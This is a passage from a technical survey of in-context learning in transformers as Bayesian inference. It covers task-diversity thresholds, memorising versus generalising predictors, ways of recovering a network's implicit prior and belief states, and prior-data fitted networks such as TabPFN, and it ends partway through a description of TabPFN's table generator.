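In most of the experiments described so far, every training sequence came from a new task. Real training sets contain a finite number of tasks, and each task comes up many times. Suppose a designer samples 1,000 regression functions from a wide distribution and trains a network on those alone. The training prior is then the list of 1,000 functions, and the ideal predictor treats every new function as one of them. But the designer usually cares about the wide distribution. The trained network may acquire either prior, or something in between.

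### Two predictors for one training set

Linear regression is the standard test case. Each task is a vector w of d coefficients, and each example pairs a random input x with an output y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The designer draws M vectors from a standard normal distribution and trains the model only on those M tasks.

The memorising predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior gives each of the M training vectors a probability of 1/M. Its estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of those vectors:

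ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)].

The inner sum runs over the examples in the prompt, so a training vector that fits them badly gets little weight.

The generalising predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the normal distribution itself. Its estimate is that of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

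Here the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The training vectors do not appear in this formula.

In one dimension a task is a slope. Suppose the training slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains one example with x = 1 and y = 0.2. The slope +1 misses the output by 0.8 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.2. The ratio of their weights is therefore exp(−1.28) to exp(−2.88), or about 5 to 1, and the memorising estimate is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. The ridge estimate is 0.2/(1 + 0.25) = 0.16.

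More data pushes the two estimates further apart. After ten examples at x = 1 with an average output of 0.2, the memorising estimate is almost 1, while the ridge estimate is 0.195. But if the true slope is one of the training slopes, the memorising predictor does much better. A single output of 1.0 moves its estimate to 0.999, while the ridge estimate only reaches 0.8.

As M grows, the training vectors fill the space more densely and the memorising estimate approaches the ridge estimate. A network trained on enough tasks would therefore generalise even if it fitted the training prior exactly. The interesting cases are those where the two estimates still differ.

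### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a trained transformer resembles. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences. Each task had 8 coefficients, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so only the coefficient vectors recurred.

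With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, performing close to optimally on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it departed from that predictor, and it needed far fewer tasks than the predictor did to approach ridge regression. The researchers also tested it on vectors halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, its error there matched the memorising predictor's. With 1,024 its error was lower but still above that of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

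They then kept the tasks fixed and increased the amount of training. With between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training produced more memorisation, as one would expect from repeating the same tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, it instead moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which this effect reverses, and it was the same whether the extra training came from larger batches or more steps.

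The threshold rose slowly with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. But the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficient vectors grows exponentially. Close neighbours in the training set therefore do not fully explain the transformer's success on new tasks.

Bai and Huang (2026) use "task diversity" in a different sense in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, which derives an exact formula for how the weights of a one-layer linear-attention network change during training. In their set-up, every training example has its own coefficient vector, so adding tasks also adds data. Raventós and colleagues could vary the number of tasks and the amount of data separately, which is necessary for the threshold to show up.

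### Why the network misses its own optimum

Above the threshold, the transformer had a higher training loss than the memorising predictor. It therefore failed to minimise the training objective, but this failure is useful for performance on new tasks, which the objective does not reward.

A calculation in log loss suggests that memorising would still help with 2¹⁵ tasks, although the transformer minimised squared error, so the scale is only a rough guide. By the bound on rare tasks, the memorising predictor's regret is at most 15 bits, while the generalising predictor's regret over 16 examples in this setting averages about 22 bits. Memorising would therefore reduce the loss by about 7 bits per sequence, and this advantage would fade only as the number of tasks approached 2²², or about four million.

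Another possibility is that the transformer did memorise the tasks, but imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled this by replacing each training vector in the memorising prior with a normal distribution centred on it. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this smoothed prior, even with the width that gave the prior its best results. They also enlarged the transformer's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, from 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and the threshold did not change.

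Increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, consistently lowered the threshold, but it also made predictions above the threshold slightly less like ridge regression. The researchers therefore suspect that ordinary training includes some implicit regularisation that favours the generalising solution. This regularisation would come from the architecture and optimiser.

Such a preference might favour ridge regression because its formula is the same for every training set. With 2¹⁵ tasks, a network that uses the memorising predictor's formula has to store 262,144 coefficients and compare the prompt with every task vector.

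### Generalisation that fades during training

Which of the two priors a model acquires also depends on when training stops. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt contained eight labelled images, three of them from the same class as the image to be labelled. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could solve the task either by copying the label of a matching image in the prompt or by storing all 1,600 labels in its weights.

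To separate the two, the researchers tested the networks on prompts with two classes whose labels they had randomly reassigned to 0 and 1. Only a network that uses the labels in the prompt can exceed 50% accuracy on these. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell back over tens of millions of steps while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. The decline is surprising because copying from the prompt was enough to solve every training example.

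Deeper networks did not retain the ability better. Adding classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images each worked much better than 1,600 classes of 160. A designer who wants the wider prior should therefore collect more distinct tasks before more examples of each.

Class frequency also mattered. When frequencies followed a moderately skewed power law, as word frequencies do, the ability emerged much later and then declined slowly. With a more extreme skew, it never emerged. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, seemed to prevent the decline.

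Panwar and colleagues had seen the same reversal in regression, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in more detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sets of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks, and one on unlimited tasks. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so they could compare every network on the first task, which all of them had trained on.

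They collected the networks' predictions on that task throughout training and looked for the main directions in which these varied. One of the top two directions corresponded to the difference between the memorising and generalising predictors, although the analysis had no information about either. Networks with an intermediate number of tasks first moved towards ridge regression, then turned towards the memorising predictor. (The two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also differed in other ways.)

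A preference for simplicity could explain why the generalising solution appears first, and the memorising solution's lower training loss explains why the generalising solution later fades, but neither explains both. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that training trades off loss against complexity, and that this tradeoff changes during training. They report that estimates of their networks' complexity support this.

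### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference over two hypotheses, the memorising predictor and the generalising one. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

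ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors. In theory, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it, but this length can't be computed. The researchers instead compressed each predictor's code, together with any table of tasks it needs, and used the compressed size in bits.

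The loss term is close to zero early in training, so the complexity term outweighs it and the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. As training continues, the loss term grows until it outweighs the complexity term, and the model switches to the memorising predictor. Adding tasks increases K_mem and usually shrinks ΔL, both of which delay the switch.

The formula has three fitted parameters:

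- α sets how quickly additional training loses its value as evidence. A Bayesian learner would use every sequence fully, which corresponds to α = 0.
- β sets how heavily complexity counts.
- γ sets the overall weight of the evidence from training.

The log odds then determine the weights for averaging the two predictors' forecasts. The memorising forecast gets a weight of 12% at log odds of −2 and 88% at +2.

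The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification, and a task called Balls and Urns, where the network predicts draws from an urn with unknown proportions. They varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the network's width, which gave 72 combinations with 11 training runs each. They fitted the parameters on 80% of the checkpoints in each combination and held back the rest. In regression, the formula's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs (R² = 0.97). The rank correlation in Balls and Urns was also 0.97, and the agreement in classification was 0.92.

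These figures are slightly inflated, because any average of the two predictors fits well wherever they nearly agree. A stricter test compares the predicted weight on memorising with the network's measured position between the two predictors. The correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three tasks.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorisation takes over:

t* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

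If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would make t* sixteen times as long. The formula thus predicts that the time to memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks. To check this in Balls and Urns, Wurgaft and colleagues trained on up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps, on 256 tasks for 2 million and on 512 tasks for 10 million. The time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but memorisation came later than predicted in the two longest runs. If ΔL is close enough to zero, t* is so long that the model keeps generalising for any practical amount of training.

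Wider networks memorised more. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, the fitted β fell exponentially, as if larger networks penalised complexity less. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that embedding size did not affect the threshold, but the two studies measured different things. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close a network was to each predictor, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of tasks at which the effect of extra training reverses.

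The weakest part of the account is its measure of complexity. In 16-dimensional classification with few tasks, the two predictors' compressed code was about the same size, yet the transformers clearly favoured memorising. The researchers got a good fit only after multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. A predictor may be hard for a transformer to implement even when its Python code is short, or easy when the code is long. The formula also assumes a preference for simple predictors without explaining where it comes from.

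Networks trained with a constant learning rate also departed from the formula, which predicts that they eventually memorise completely. They often stopped partway between the two predictors instead. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them back to the predicted path. In regression, this worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

### Does the threshold last, and is the result Bayesian?

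If this account is right, a network trained above the task-diversity threshold will still switch to memorisation eventually, as long as memorising lowers the loss. Adding more tasks only delays the switch. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this conclusion rests only on the distance to ridge regression. They also measured the distance to the memorising predictor in regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks. Both distances shrank during training, but the distance to the memorising predictor shrank faster. With 64 tasks, the distance to ridge regression fell at first and later rose. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the same reversal with more tasks, given enough training.

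This is a good objection to the argument, but it does not show that the original networks would have memorised. The newer experiments used at most 2¹² tasks, fewer than the original threshold, and their noise variance was about an eighth as large. Nobody has reported training the original set-up long enough to see whether the networks would start to memorise.

The two groups also disagree about whether to call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues use the term because the behaviour departs from the Bayesian predictor for the tasks used in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask under which assumptions the behaviour is Bayesian. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for the wider distribution, and a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors may be right to choose ridge regression even though it does not minimise the training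 loss.

The two groups disagree little about the facts. Both accept that the network's implicit prior can be much wider than its training prior. The drawback of using "Bayesian" more broadly is that it requires a measure of simplicity and an allowance for inefficient learning, both of which the researchers fit to the network's behaviour.

It also fits less well for networks halfway between the two predictors. In the formula, training fixes the weights of the average, and the prompt does not change them. In the one-dimensional example, equal weights give an estimate of (0.66 + 0.16)/2 = 0.41. A Bayesian reasoner who started with equal probabilities for the two priors would update them after seeing the example. An output of 0.2 is more than twice as probable under the normal prior, so the weight on memorising would drop to 0.28 and the estimate to 0.30. If a network averages with fixed weights,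 in general no single prior over tasks reproduces its predictions.

### Competing circuits in a Markov-chain task

The loss-complexity account predicts behaviour without reference to the network's internals. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. A predictor can estimate the next state by counting which states have followed the current one, which works for any chain. It can also infer which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities.

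They found a separate circuit for each strategy. The generalising circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. The memorising circuit turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain. The average seems to encode a posterior over the training chains, which the memorising predictor needs.

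All the networks began with a crude generalising strategy that used only the overall frequency of each state. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorise, while those trained on more abruptly formed an induction head and generalised well.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to how quickly the memorising circuit and the induction head form. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head forms after about the same number of steps however many there are. Whichever circuit predicts well first then receives most of the training signal, and the other stops developing.

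They tested this by slowing only the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which chain it was on, raised the number tenfold. Slowing a circuit's learning changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the finished predictor, so a trade-off between the two cannot by itself explain why more chains were needed. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit α, β and γ to match the increase, but the parameters would then describe the effect of learning speed without explaining it.

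The outcome also depends on chance. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, although the formula gives the same answer for all 64.

For larger sets of chains, the results agree better with the loss-complexity account. Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains generalised for a while and then memorised. The generalising phase lasted longer with more chains, and its duration followed a curve that goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. The share of chains that the networks memorised gave a similar limit, of about 5,000.

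Gibson and colleagues propose that above this limit a network of this size never memorises, because it can't store and retrieve so many sets of probabilities. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the limit tenfold. If the proposal is right, generalisation is permanent beyond some number of tasks, which would partly support Raventós and colleagues. It remains a hypothesis, because the training loss was still falling slowly and the network might memorise if trained for longer. A capacity limit also fits poorly with the regression threshold, which did not move when the embeddings were made eight times as large.

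### How much data it takes to learn the tasks

The memorising predictor has the exact training tasks built in, while a network has to learn them from data. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data this takes. Their task is Balls and Urns with documents in place of draws. Each of the M topics is a set of probabilities for V words, and each of the N training documents contains T words from a single topic.

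The generalising predictor here extends the rule for coins under a uniform prior. It gives each word a probability of (its count so far + 1)/(words so far + V). The memorising predictor stores the M topics and infers which one the document comes from.

Cagnetta and Christensen consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows how many topics there are but has to estimate them from the training documents. Its average loss per word exceeds the memorising predictor's by about

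M(V − 1) / (2NT),

measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is half the number of unknown probabilities divided by the number of words in the training set. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, it comes to 62/N. The excess is therefore 0.1 nats after 620 documents and 0.01 after 6,200.

Before training on any documents, this learner makes exactly the same forecasts as the generalising predictor, because a topic it has no data on could be anything in the wider distribution. So even a learner with no special preference for simplicity would generalise first and specialise later.

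An actual network must also learn the counting rule. Cagnetta and Christensen treat this rule as a table of V² numbers and estimate that it becomes useful after about V²/(2TG) documents, where G is the average improvement over guessing every word equally often. This estimate does not depend on the number of topics. When there are few topics, the network can learn them before it learns the rule, but when there are many, it learns the rule first, and the period in which it generalises grows in proportion to M.

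One-layer transformers matched these predictions closely, with no fitted parameters. Their losses for different numbers of words and topics fell on a single curve when plotted against NT/(MV), the number of training words per unknown probability. Performance on new topics improved at the predicted point, then got worse as this ratio passed one. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network inevitably loses its ability to generalise as the training set grows, unless something limits its size or training. They also object to the word "memorising", because this predictor stores the topics, not the documents, and still handles new documents on those topics.

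Their theory counts what the network has to estimate instead of assuming that it prefers simplicity, but it does not explain the regression threshold. At 2¹⁵ tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer had seen about two billion examples, or 7,800 for each of the 262,144 task coefficients. In the topic model, specialisation begins at a ratio of about one. If regression follows a similar law, the transformer had far more data than it needed to learn its training tasks, yet it still behaved like ridge regression. In that case, it must have failed to memorise them because of limited capacity, slow optimisation or a real preference for the simpler predictor.

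## Recovering the prior from a trained model

The experiments on limited sets of tasks compared a network's forecasts with those of two candidate predictors. Such a comparison can only choose between priors that someone has already proposed, and it may not distinguish even those, because different priors can give the same forecasts. Researchers have therefore looked for the prior in sequences that the network generates, and for Bayesian beliefs in its activations.

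### Different priors with the same forecasts

Suppose one predictor has a uniform prior over θ, a coin's probability of heads, and another has a prior that gives equal weight to two values of θ, about 0.211 and 0.789. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, 0.667 after one head and 0.75 after two heads. They agree after every history of up to two flips because these forecasts depend only on the averages of θ, θ² and θ³, which are the same under both priors. Their forecasts first differ on the fourth flip. After three heads, the uniform prior gives 0.800 and the two-value prior gives 0.778. A trained network's errors could easily hide a difference of that size.

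Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression. Each task has two coefficients, and a single example with inputs (1, 1) and output 1 shows that they add up to about 1. A Gaussian prior favours an even split. A spike-and-slab prior, which assumes that coefficients are often exactly zero, favours solutions where one coefficient is about 1 and the other is 0. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the mean prediction for the inputs (1, −1) is 0 under either prior. But the Gaussian prior makes outputs near 0 the most likely, while the spike-and-slab prior makes outputs near 1 and −1 the most likely. A network trained on squared error outputs only the mean, which hides this difference.

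### Sampling from the implicit prior

Aswadi and colleagues use a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which needs only the model's forecasts. For coins, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty prompt and sample a flip from the model's forecast.
2. Add that flip to the input, sample the next one from the new forecast, and continue for several hundred flips.
3. Calculate the share of heads. This is one approximate sample from the implicit prior.
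4. Repeat many times to build up a picture of the whole prior.

To sample from the posterior instead, start with the observed flips and include them in the share.

The method works because the model conditions on its own samples as if they were observed data. Under a uniform prior, for example, a first sampled head raises the forecast probability of another head to 0.667. The share of heads in each run eventually settles on a value, and by de Finetti's theorem these values follow the implicit prior across runs. The two coin predictors above are easy to tell apart this way, since runs from the first settle anywhere between 0 and 1, while runs from the second settle only near 0.211 or 0.789.

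For other tasks, only the calculation in the third step changes:

| Task family | Task parameter | Estimate from each sequence | Length generated | Prior samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Probability of heads | Share of heads | 450 flips | 1,000 |
| Urns | Proportions of 12 colours | Share of each colour | 255 draws | 1,024 |
| Regression | 8 coefficients | Least-squares fit | 56 examples | 3,000 |
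| Markov chains | 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities | Transition counts, with one added to each | 400 steps | 1,024 |

In regression the model predicts only outputs, so the researchers supply a random input at each step. Stopping after a finite number of steps adds some error. For example, the share of heads in 450 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 0.024.

### What the samples showed

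The coin model's samples matched both its uniform training prior and the correct posterior. Aswadi and colleagues trained the other models on limited sets of tasks, so each could have learned either the memorising predictor's prior or the generalising predictor's.

With eight training tasks for urns and regression, and four for Markov chains, the recovered priors matched the list of training tasks. After a prompt from a familiar task, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising posterior. As the number of tasks grew, the posteriors moved towards the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they approached the generalising posterior early in training and the memorising one later. The earlier comparisons of forecasts showed the same main patterns.

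For urns, the posterior samples on prompts of 16 draws shifted from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew, but the forecasts did not. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the network behaving more like the memorising predictor early in a sequence. This complicates the interpretation, because an exact Bayesian predictor uses the same prior at every position. If the network's behaviour changes along the sequence, the samples may describe its later forecasts better than its early ones.

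The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a network with about 100,000 weights has to track 90 free parameters for the chains, compared with 11 for urns. Estimating the transition probabilities also adds error, so even a perfect predictor would produce samples that differ somewhat from its prior. In 400 steps, each of the ten states comes up about 40 times, so adding one to every count moves each estimated probability a fifth of the way towards 0.1.

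The clearest failure came in regression, when the researchers gave the model trained on eight tasks a prompt with eight examples from a new task. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. They leave two explanations open. The network may really depart from both posteriors on unfamiliar prompts, which is plausible because such prompts are very rare in training. Or the network may not meet the conditions that predictive Monte Carlo requires, in which case the samples don't come from an implicit posterior.

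### When the samples describe a real prior

De Finetti's theorem requires exchangeable sequences, which standard transformers don't guarantee. Weaker conditions can be enough if the forecasts in each run converge and the order of later observations stops mattering. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* points out that the method therefore doesn't work for every sequence model.

The weaker conditions limit the drift, which is the average change in the forecast when the model conditions on one more of its own samples. For coins, let g be the current probability of heads, and let g_H and g_T be the forecasts after a further head or tail. The drift is

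g × g_H + (1 − g) × g_T − g.

Under a uniform prior, after three heads and a tail, the predicted probability of heads is g = 2/3. It becomes g_H = 5/7 after another head and g_T = 4/7 after another tail, so the expected change, or drift, is zero. The martingale property requires zero drift at every step. The quasi-martingale condition allows some drift, provided the average sizes of the drifts have a finite sum over an infinite sequence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) propose a weaker "signed" condition that lets upward and downward drifts cancel. Aswadi and colleagues know of no comparable relaxations for Markov chains. The theorem for that case requires that a sequence's probability depend only on its first state and its transition counts, and that every state keep recurring.

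Aswadi and colleagues report that TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables to make predictions on real ones, violates both the martingale property and a relaxed version that bounds the drift at each step. Intervals based on the relaxed version still contained the true value about as often as they should, so the relaxed condition may be stricter than necessary.

Tests of the quasi-martingale condition on TabPFN were inconclusive because sampling noise overwhelmed the signal. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. After n observations, one more observation typically changes a forecast by about 1/n. If we estimate the drift (the expected change) by averaging over S sampled observations, the estimate will be off by about 1/(n√S), even if the true drift is zero. Summed over n, the sizes of these errors grow like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. A model with no drift could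 therefore appear to fail unless the number of samples is enormous. A finite run also can't confirm the condition, because it applies to an infinite sequence.

In a coin model the drift can be calculated exactly, which removes the noise. Fortini and colleagues trained two such models, one for 600 steps and one for 50,000. Both were consistent with the signed condition, although the first still showed some bias in its drift. Neither met the quasi-martingale condition that an earlier version of their theorem required. Fortini and colleagues have not tested the signed condition on TabPFN, where the same noise would be a problem.

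Their theorem also gives an approximate posterior without generating any sequences. For a coin, the posterior is roughly normal around the current forecast, with variance

(1/n²) × Σ k²Δₖ²,

where Δₖ is the change in the forecast after the k-th flip. This is much cheaper than predictive Monte Carlo, but the approximation is for long contexts, where the prior usually has little effect. It is therefore more useful for measuring uncertainty than for recovering a prior.

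Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their own models. They argue that a match between the samples and a known prior or posterior is enough to validate the samples. Unfortunately, this means predictive Monte Carlo is most trustworthy when the prior or posterior is already known.

### Beliefs in a network's activations

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for Bayesian beliefs inside a small transformer trained on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief here is the posterior over the current hidden state of this one fixed process, not over which task is in use.

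Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about each state at the corners. If η is the current belief, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The repeated updates produce a fractal pattern of points in the triangle.

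The researchers then fitted a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts the belief from the network's activations. The 64-dimensional activations contained a plane where the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and persisted when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the pattern disappeared.

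In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-token forecast, so a probe can't distinguish the two. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network thus kept information useful only for later predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

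These experiments didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. The exact update is sequential because each belief depends on the previous one, but attention combines information from all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) develops a theory of Bayesian updating under this constraint. The theory uses the eigenvalues of the process's transition matrices to predict the attention patterns, the intermediate pattern after attention, and the final belief geometry.

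Agarwal and colleagues studied what the attention and feedforward layers each do in their transformers. Probes for the posterior's entropy improved most across the feedforward layers. They conclude that attention mainly retrieves the relevant information, while the feedforward layers do most of the numerical updating. They also trained a version of their hidden-state model without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length, but rose to 1.79 bits on sequences of 50. The full model's error on sequences of 50 was 0.029 bits.

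The internal summary can also be cruder than the posterior. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small models that inferred a hidden cause from its effects. After attention, the direction that seemed to represent the posterior took only three values, for positive, negative and conflicting evidence. The true posterior took five, because it also depends on the amount of evidence.

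### What a linear probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a linear calculation can recover the belief from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed the difference using Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000095. But when the researchers shifted the activations along the probe's directions, the network's forecasts barely changed.

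The reason lies in how regression weights each independent direction of variation in the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n).

Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. Suppose a direction that the network uses has variance 5 and covariance 1 with the belief, while an unused direction has variance 0.00000001 and covariance 0.00001. The used direction gets a weight of 0.2 and the unused one gets 1,000. Ridge regression uses a positive λ. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.2 and 0.001.

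Emneby and colleagues chose λ by testing how well each ridge probe could steer the forecasts. The best probe steered them mostly as Bayes' rule predicts, although its error in reading beliefs was about 40 times the least-squares probe's. So the network uses a representation of the belief, but the directions that steer the forecasts give a visibly distorted picture of the triangle. Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the least-squares probe still read beliefs about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe on that data.

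A probe can also succeed when the network has not learned the process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a student model trained on text whose hidden variable moved between eight states. A linear probe could read the correct posterior from the student's activations. But the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the same states but had not learned the transitions between them, because a long enough passage in one state reveals that state without knowledge of the transitions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with an untrained transformer and tests whether interventions on a proposed state have the specific effects expected.

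Another limitation of probes is that they can support a proposed prior but can't discover an unknown one. To fit a probe, the researcher must first calculate the correct beliefs, which requires a model of the process and a starting prior. Even the support a probe gives may be weak. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the beliefs appropriate to a different version of the process. These probes did worse when the versions were less alike, but still better than the similarity between the two sets of beliefs would predict.

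### Changing the belief inside the network

Intervening on a model's activations provides stronger evidence. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a transformer that represents its beliefs about two interacting agents in separate parts of its activations. Replacing the belief about one agent changed its forecasts almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Blending the old and new beliefs in different proportions also worked, which suggests the transformer had learned a general relation between beliefs and forecasts.

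Balcells and colleagues tested six open language models with up to about nine billion parameters. Each model read 20,000 letters from each of 40 different hidden Markov processes. The best probes had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions, depending on the model and process. The models had no special training on these processes, so they must have learned to predict them from the context.

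To change a belief, the researchers fitted a regression in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations. This avoids the problem with least-squares probes because it doesn't divide by the variance of an activation direction. They then moved the activations at the last ten positions towards those expected for another belief. In the later layers, this shifted the forecasts towards those implied by the new belief, often with about the same accuracy as the unmodified model. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target forecasts.

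The intervention may have worked partly by changing the next-token forecast directly, since that forecast is a linear function of the belief. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed beliefs without changing the next-token forecast. They could still read the change in later layers, but it is unresolved whether it affects predictions beyond the next token. Emneby and colleagues' test on Mess3 has a similar limitation. They intervened after the last layer, where activations affect only the current forecast, so the test doesn't show that the network uses the belief to calculate the next one.

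## Designed priors tested on real data

An engineer can design a prior instead of recovering one from a trained network. The engineer writes a program that generates artificial tasks, trains a network on them, and applies the network to real data. If the training tasks set the prior, then the program defines it, and the network should do well on real problems that roughly fit the program's assumptions.

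Nobody knows the task distribution behind real data, so researchers have no exact Bayesian answer to check the network against and compare it with other methods instead. Outperforming those methods is weak evidence about the prior, because they usually also differ in architecture, preprocessing and computing time. The most useful comparisons change only the prior, but few exist.

### Prior-data fitted networks

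Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) set out the general method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, learns as follows:

1. A program draws a task from the prior, such as a random function.
2. The program draws a dataset from that task and hides the labels of some rows.
3. The network receives the labelled rows and the inputs of the hidden ones, and outputs a probability distribution for each hidden label.
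4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on the hidden labels, and the process starts again with a new task.

The trained network takes a real dataset as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass, with its weights fixed. The ideal output is the posterior predictive distribution under the designed prior, for the same reason as in the coin experiments.

To train a PFN, the engineer only needs to be able to sample from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to approximate a posterior by random sampling, also needs a formula for the relative probability of each task, and it has to start over on every dataset. A PFN does most of its computation once, during training. With a prior over small neural networks, a PFN matched the accuracy of a leading MCMC method about 10,000 times faster.

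The network receives no information about row order, so reordering a dataset doesn't change its forecasts. For numerical labels, it divides the number line into intervals and assigns a probability to each, so its forecast can have two peaks, unlike that of a network trained on squared error.

Müller and colleagues first used Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which exact forecasts are available. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones and remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples.

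They then compared two priors on small samples from 20 real tables, with 30 labelled rows per sample. In one prior, the labels for the artificial rows came from a Gaussian process. In the other, they came from a neural network with a random architecture and random weights. Among eight methods, the PFN with the neural-network prior had an average rank of 2.8 and the one with the Gaussian-process prior 3.8. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, averaged 3.4 after separate tuning for each dataset. The neural-network prior also gave more reliable probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.025 compared with 0.067.

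This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the prior, because both PFNs use the same method. But the researchers had adjusted the neural-network prior's mix of architectures on six other real datasets, so some of its advantage may come from that tuning.

### How TabPFN generates its tables

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others, such as patients' diagnoses from their ages and test results. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented its second version.

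Their prior consists of structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. To make one table, the generator takes these steps:

1. It draws the size of the table, the number of columns and the complexity of the causal graph.
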